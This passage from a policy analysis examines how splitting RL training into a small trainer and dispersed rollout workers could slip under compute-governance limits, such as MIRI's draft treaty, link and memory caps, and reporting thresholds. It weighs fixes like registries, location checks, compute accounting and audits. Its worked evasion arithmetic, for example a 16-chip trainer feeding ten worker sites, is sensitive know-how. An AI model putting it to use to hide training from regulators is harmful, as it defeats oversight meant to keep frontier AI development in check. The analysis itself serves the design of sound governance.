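times as long as it would without the limit. For a run like Grok 4, half the chip time is pre-training. The RL half also contains some tightly coupled work, because the trainer has to pool its gradients. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer did about 18% of the computing. With the same proportions, *t* would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.6.

Scher and Thiergart designed their pods to slow training about a hundredfold. If tightly coupled work makes up 60% of a project (*t* = 0.6) and runs 100 times slower (*s* = 100), the project takes about 60 times as long. The loosely coupled work accounts for only 0.4 times the original duration, so making it faster would hardly help.

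The next table varies both numbers. The last column uses an *s* of 6, because Epoch AI calculated that pre-training spread over 10,000 groups with DiLoCo would need about six times as much compute.

| Project | *t* | Time if *s* = 100 | Time if *s* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training is 100 times post-training, as before late 2024 | 0.99 | 99 times | 6 times |
| Pre-training and RL are equal, as reported for Grok 4 | 0.59 | 60 times | 4 times |
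| RL is ten times pre-training | 0.26 | 26 times | 2.3 times |
| RL on an existing base model | 0.18 | 19 times | 1.9 times |
| Synthetic data only | 0 | No delay | No delay |

These results change somewhat with how RL compute is split between generating rollouts and training. In the PipelineRL experiments, 48 chips generated rollouts and 80 trained the model. With the same split, a run with equal amounts of pre-training and RL compute would have a *t* of 0.81 and an 81-fold delay. If rollouts took ten times as much compute as training, which is plausible for long agent tasks, *t* would be 0.55 and the delay 55-fold.

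A strict limit therefore still works across the whole range of estimates for new frontier models. When *s* is 100, a developer would have to cut *t* to about 1% to keep the delay below twofold. But the delay is roughly proportional to *s*, so better methods for dispersed pre-training weaken the limit far more than a shift to RL does. Halving *t* only halves the delay, while lowering *s* from 100 to 6 reduces it about fifteenfold.

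### Only the trainer has to fit

The formula treats the trainer as if the limit slowed it like pre-training. A developer can avoid this by keeping the whole trainer inside one group of chips that is small enough to be legal or unregistered. If a limit allows *N* chips in a group and the rollouts take *k* times as much compute as the trainer, the complete RL run can use

(1 + *k*) × *N*

chips. INTELLECT-2's *k* of 4.5 gives 5.5*N*. The table applies several published systems' proportions to the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty allows in an unregistered group. Except for INTELLECT-2, *k* is simply the number of chips generating rollouts divided by the number training.

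| System | *k* | Chips in the run | With *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | 0.6 | 1.6*N* | 26 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 2.75 | 3.75*N* | 60 |
| Khatri and colleagues | 4 | 5*N* | 80 |
| INTELLECT-2 | 4.5 | 5.5*N* | 88 |

At INTELLECT-2's ratio of rollout to training compute, a single group of *N* chips that generated rollouts and trained on them would spend less than a fifth of its time training. Moving the rollouts to other chips makes the run 5.5 times as fast. By Ord's exchange rate, 5.5 times as much RL improves a model about as much as using 2.3 times as many tokens per answer. That is a useful advantage, but far smaller than the gain from a new generation of models.

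*k* can rise without any more learning, because small groups of chips can be up to 2.5 times less efficient at generating rollouts. The full 2.5-fold loss would raise INTELLECT-2's *k* to about 11, and the evader would have to hide about 200 chips to get the same training that 88 would otherwise provide.

The evader might also divide the trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments used four trainer groups. Four groups of 16 chips each, plus their workers, would total 352 chips. It is unknown whether this would still work with hundreds of trainer groups, and RL's advantage over dispersed pre-training would shrink because the groups would have to exchange their changes to the model.

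### A base model that already exists

How much RL matters as a loophole depends mostly on whether the evader already has a good base model. Training DeepSeek-V3 on a single group of 16 chips would have taken 20 years. At INTELLECT-2's proportions, an evader with 88 chips would need about 70 days to do as much RL as it took to turn V3 into R1.

This comparison covers only computing power. A trainer for a model of V3's size would far exceed the draft treaty's memory limit. An unregistered trainer could hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. An evader would have to choose a smaller base model or keep some of the trainer's data in ordinary memory, which would be slower.

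Small base models may not be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Governments cannot recall such models once they are released, which is why MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower compute limit for post-training.

But many downloadable models have already had a lot of RL. INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, as expected from diminishing returns. An evader who wanted ten times as much RL as R1 received would need about 1.47 million chip-hours, or nearly two years on 88 chips. By Ord's estimate, this would help about as much as letting the existing model use three times as many tokens, which the evader could do immediately. Training on a task that earlier developers neglected would probably bring larger gains.

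The leading companies' base models are much better than any that can be downloaded. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that these models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If they are right, even a complete stop to pre-training would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and a limit would have to restrict RL directly.

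Whether it does depends on *N*. With 88 chips, the RL that Grok 4 reportedly received would take about 160 years. But President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at about 100,000 H100s. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 chips. If xAI had split that many between trainer and workers in INTELLECT-2's proportions, the trainer would have needed about 36,000. If the workers had been spread across several smaller data centres, no cluster in the RL run would have been large enough to report.

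## What policy analysts conclude and how the limits could be rewritten

Analysts who have studied loosely coupled compute mostly expect limits on clusters and links to become less effective. Many also think governments can still influence AI development by controlling the chips themselves. They disagree about how soon the problem will become serious. Most of the fixes they propose depend less on how chips are connected than on who has them and how they are used.

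### Why analysts expect the limits to weaken

Ord argues that the growing use of inference will reduce the need for single large data centres. Governments would then find it harder to track new frontier models by watching the largest sites. Ord also expects customer checks by cloud companies and chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, since more companies could supply the computing power.

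Thresholds on training compute would become less reliable too. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. Ord would keep the thresholds anyway, because heavily trained models also gain from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. One possible adjustment is to cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models with more than 10^24 if they were post-trained to reason at length. This would cover a developer that put most of its effort into RL on a mid-sized base model, but it would also cover many fairly ordinary models. Ord acknowledges that it would also make the thresholds less clear-cut and so harder to apply.

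Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and nobody is in overall charge, though no project had fully achieved this by mid-2025. A government can order the organiser of a distributed run to stop, but there might be no way to shut down a fully decentralised run. RL with a single trainer is closer to distributed training, even if volunteers own the rollout workers, because whoever runs the trainer can end the run.

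Kryś and colleagues consider post-training particularly well suited to slow links, but they think export controls remain relevant because training over slow links does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that works. They suggest that the controls might also cover networking equipment inside servers and chips' memory speed. Ord has less confidence in export controls. The two views are compatible because Ord is concerned with the spread of capable models, which a developer can run or improve with fairly few chips, while Kryś and colleagues are concerned with who leads at the frontier, where developers need a great many chips.

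Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that governments could use to stop large training runs everywhere. They include fixed sets because data centres could adopt a version of them soon, but call their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". Streaming DiLoCo had already weakened the case for fixed sets, and a developer could split a run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit. They would therefore use fixed sets only alongside measures that track or limit total compute over time. Their reasoning is about pre-training, but it applies even more strongly to RL.

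In modelling for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI found that dispersed hardware could exceed the proposed training thresholds, at extra cost.

Limits on links remain popular despite these doubts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include limits on bandwidth or latency. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, so few depend on link limits alone.

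### Whether the danger is still small

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say fears about dispersed training are overstated. Frontier training takes so many chips, whether in one building or many, that only about a dozen companies own enough, and governments can track those companies' purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and they could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several of them. Secret sites would also be hard to build, because each would still be large and the owner would have to lay a lot of fibre between them.

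The argument about ownership has held up fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use. Outsiders can therefore still see roughly who has most of the world's AI computing power.

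The argument about fibre is weaker for RL because a trainer that sends only the changed weights can often use an ordinary internet connection, which needs no construction. Transformer's article ends with a similar warning that a shift to RL might remove the need for the large facilities and fibre projects that make dispersed training easy to notice. In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned that researchers did not yet understand RL well.

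Their size still makes frontier training runs somewhat harder to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A run with 200,000 chips would be visible even if its owner split it among ten sites of 20,000 each, but satellites would not detect a run with a hundred chips.

The danger is therefore still small for a rule meant to track the leading companies, but it is already serious for one like MIRI's draft treaty, which depends on detecting groups of 17 chips. Heim and Pilz also assume that the government wants to find the chips, so their argument offers little reassurance about a state that helps its own developers hide them.

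### Counting rollouts and synthetic data

One fix is to count all the computing that contributes to a model, wherever it takes place, without changing the definition of a cluster. The European Union already does much of this. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe how to estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture. Developers must count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Ord reads the Act as also counting inference that a developer carries out during training.

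Counting the rollouts could have put INTELLECT-2 well above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Its trainer alone did at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

A fuller count would catch developers who report honestly but would otherwise leave out most of their RL. It would not reveal an undeclared run, because an inspector can only add up work that the developer has recorded or someone has found. It also would not address inference after training. Ord points out that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a company places a model on the European market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

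The main drawback is awkward bookkeeping. Prime Intellect rejected more than half of the solutions in SYNTHETIC-1, and industry has objected to counting synthetic data partly because much of it never reaches the final training set. If developers may leave out rejected text, the total depends on how strictly they filter, but if they must include it, a developer whose first attempts fail comes closer to the limit without getting a better model. The method of measurement matters even more. The two totals for SYNTHETIC-1 differ by a factor of thirty, so a workable rule would have to specify which method to use.

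Counting more kinds of work toward a fixed threshold also brings more models above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

### Defining a cluster by its work or its memory

A rule can also treat chips as one cluster if they work on the same project, whatever the speed of the links between them. MIRI's draft treaty already contains such a clause, and better compression does not weaken it.

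The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things inspectors can examine. Proving that chips are working together is harder, because it depends on what the owner is doing with the results. O'Gara and colleagues note that finding the boundaries of a single cluster is already hard, and that working out how many clusters take part in one training run may be harder still. Investigating joint work also involves many more chip owners, which adds to concerns about privacy.

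A broad definition of a cluster covers too much, including a company that serves one chatbot from thirty cities, because its chips are also networked to perform a workload together. A narrower rule could count chips together only if their output helps to change the same set of weights. That would include chips that generate rollouts and synthetic data but leave out chips that only serve customers. However, an inspector would have to trace where the output went, possibly months after the chips produced it.

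Memory is much easier to check. Rahman recommended the 1,280 GB limit that MIRI has since added to its draft, and estimates that it would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to pre-train a model of the same quality. It would raise the cost of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50%. More sites would also require more purchases and staff, giving investigators more to find.

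For RL, a memory limit mainly restricts the size of model that an unregistered trainer can hold, and it leaves most rollouts alone.

Rahman considers the burden on other users low because workstations and standard H100 servers stay well below the limit. That will change as chips improve. A single eight-chip B300 server already exceeds the limit, so even a small company that bought one would have to register it.

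### A trainer with ten worker sites

Suppose a developer trains one model on 96 H100s, with 16 in a trainer and the other 80 split among ten rollout workers at different sites. Each worker is one eight-chip server with a 590 Mb/s connection to the trainer. A frontier company could use the same arrangement on a much larger scale. If it divided 200,000 H100s in INTELLECT-2's proportions, the trainer would have about 36,000 chips and each of the ten sites about 16,400.

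| Test | 96 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not covered | Not covered, because the largest site has about a third of the required power |
| Proposed Commerce rule | Not covered | One cluster, but only if the links exceed 300 Gbit/s |
| Draft treaty: chips in the same place | Not covered | Eleven separate clusters |
| Draft treaty: links above 25 Gbit/s | Not covered, because the links total 5.9 Gbit/s | One cluster if the links are fast enough |
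| Draft treaty: chips networked to work together | One cluster | One cluster |

The memory test does not change these results. It covers only groups with more than 1,280 GB, while each small worker has 640 GB and the small trainer has exactly 1,280 GB. At the frontier scale, every site already has enough computing power for the treaty to cover it.

Only the joint-work clause covers the smaller project. The American rules would probably still have applied to the larger project through their separate threshold of 10^26 operations per model, provided the developer counted its rollouts.

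The draft treaty's compute ceiling raises the same issue for the smaller project. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the trainer alone would take 73 days to reach the post-training ceiling. If the workers' rollouts also counted, and the workers ran at a tenth of their theoretical speed, it would take about 36 days.

An inspector could apply the location test by counting chips, and the link test by examining cables, network equipment and contracts with telecoms companies. Proving joint work would mean showing that eleven sites worked together, when ten of them look like servers that answer questions. Payments by the same owner and copies of the same unreleased model at several sites would help. The best evidence would be at the trainer, which stores the rollouts with their scores and usually keeps older versions of the weights. An inspector who found the trainer could probably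 establish the whole arrangement, but a single worker would provide much less evidence.

Regular records of the weights could also provide evidence at the workers. Ansari describes a proposal in which a chip's built-in software periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and a short code that identifies the snapshot. Inspectors would examine the records from a sample of chips. In an RL run, a worker's weights would change every few minutes or hours, even though the worker did no training, and the codes would match versions from the trainer. A server for customers normally keeps the same weights for much longer. Ansari judges that such a system still needs research before anyone can use it.

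Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Such inspections have a precedent in a treaty that took effect in 2011, under which the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 nuclear inspections a year. Rahman expects whistleblowers to be very effective against private groups, because a project with hundreds of sites needs many staff, but not against states. They would be less useful against the smaller project considered here, because a handful of people could look after its eleven small sites.

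### Registering chips wherever they are

A registry would record every AI chip and its owner, regardless of how many chips are in one place. It would therefore list all 96 chips in the smaller project, even though none of the sites is large enough to count as a cluster. If the same company owned them all, the registry might show that too.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this approach should work well for new chips because only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its destination. This tracking works as well for one chip as for 10,000, although small thefts and diversions become more useful to an evader who needs fewer chips.

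Existing chips are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unmanageable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones. Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. This is one reason their draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms.

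A registry becomes more useful if inspectors can confirm that chips are where their owners say. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to affect location checks less than cluster limits, because the checks do not depend on how chips are connected.

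Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups, moderately effective against states, and only a small burden on everyone else. The last rating seems optimistic, because governments would learn where thousands of companies and universities keep valuable equipment. Ansari warns that chip-importing countries may also object if foreign governments can use such a system to switch off hardware remotely. A registry also cannot show whether a chip is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

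### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can look for patterns in a chip's power use, memory traffic and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though only in data centres whose owners cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when an owner tries to deceive it. It performs worse when a developer divides training among several cloud companies. In RL, this method could identify the trainer, but the workers would look like chips doing ordinary inference because they are running inference.

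An inspector could also check a declared workload by rerunning part of it. If the owner provides a list of prompts and answers, the inspector can run the same model on a sample of the prompts and compare the results. This confirms which model produced the answers, but not how the owner will use them, since an answer given to a customer could later be used as training data.

Offline licensing would not require identifying the type of work a chip is doing. Each chip would need a digital licence that expires after a set amount of computation, and the owner would then have to apply for another. The chip would use up its licence at the same rate wherever it was located and whether it was training, generating rollouts or serving customers. O'Gara and colleagues expect that improvements in decentralised training would weaken licensing less than they would weaken cluster limits. However, every company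 that runs AI models would depend on the licensing authority, even if it never trains one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more precise system that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computing had gone into it. Secure processors would pass these receipts along and add them up to get a total for the finished weights. A rollout could carry a receipt to the trainer in the same way, so the total would include work at all ten sites without anyone defining a cluster. But ordinary training text has no receipts, so the system would need a way to distinguish a book or web page from text that a model had written elsewhere.

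The necessary hardware does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Older chips would remain in use during that time. Ansari concludes that the tools an international treaty needs most are among the least developed.

### Audited accounts of a company's compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. Each company would record every job on its chips, including the user, the type of chip and the hours used, then convert the total to a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. AI systems and people would together sort the jobs by purpose.

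Larsen and Dean's proposal addresses RL directly by recording rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. It would then separate out the work that makes models more capable, which would include generating data. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for this capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The illustration also lists how much of the customer inference later feeds into training.

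This would cover the frontier version of the ten-site project well. The speed of the links would not matter, because all eleven sites would appear in the same accounts. Auditors could look for missing compute by comparing the company's records with its chip purchases and electricity bills. The smaller project would probably escape, because its owner is unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research sharply and that many cases are borderline. For example, the same coding agent might help build a safety test and then improve the training software. They would count work that serves both purposes as capabilities research, which makes cheating harder but may discourage some useful safety work. The records would also contain sensitive information, including transcripts and details of unreleased models.

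Larsen and Dean would use disclosure, which does not slow anything down by itself, to support a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They see the delay as time to prepare stronger rules, but say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

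### The burden on ordinary users

Rules that cover rollouts also tend to affect ordinary uses of AI, because a rollout worker and a customer server do the same kind of computation. They differ only in what happens to the output, and that usually happens elsewhere.

If a company trains a model on conversations with its customers, the server that answers them also produces training data. A strict rule on rollouts would have to cover that server, while an exemption for customer service would leave out some of the data the model learns from.

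Even an accurate detector could lead to many investigations of innocent users. Suppose software could distinguish rollouts from customer service with 95% accuracy, and 100 of 10,000 workloads were illegal rollouts. It would flag 95 of the illegal rollouts and 495 of the 9,900 legal workloads, so about five out of six investigations would concern an innocent user.

Limits on hardware have a similar problem. A rule that confines inference to small groups of chips raises an evader's costs only on its rollouts, but it raises the costs of a company with millions of customers on every answer. A bandwidth cap low enough to obstruct weight broadcasts could also slow legitimate inference, as the 1 Mb/s cap between pods probably would for DeepSeek-R1. Rahman advises against trying to cap the internet connections of possible sites because it would impose an extreme burden on the public.

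Scher and colleagues focused their draft treaty on training so that people could keep using existing models. They acknowledge that new methods that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning would seriously threaten the agreement. They say that if someone trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

A less burdensome approach would concentrate on trainers. Governments could require every trainer above a modest size to register and account for the rollouts and synthetic data it uses, while exempting sites that only serve customers. This would work well for leading companies, whose trainers are large and easy to find. But a trainer with 16 chips could fit in an ordinary room, and without a registry of existing chips, inspectors might never find it.
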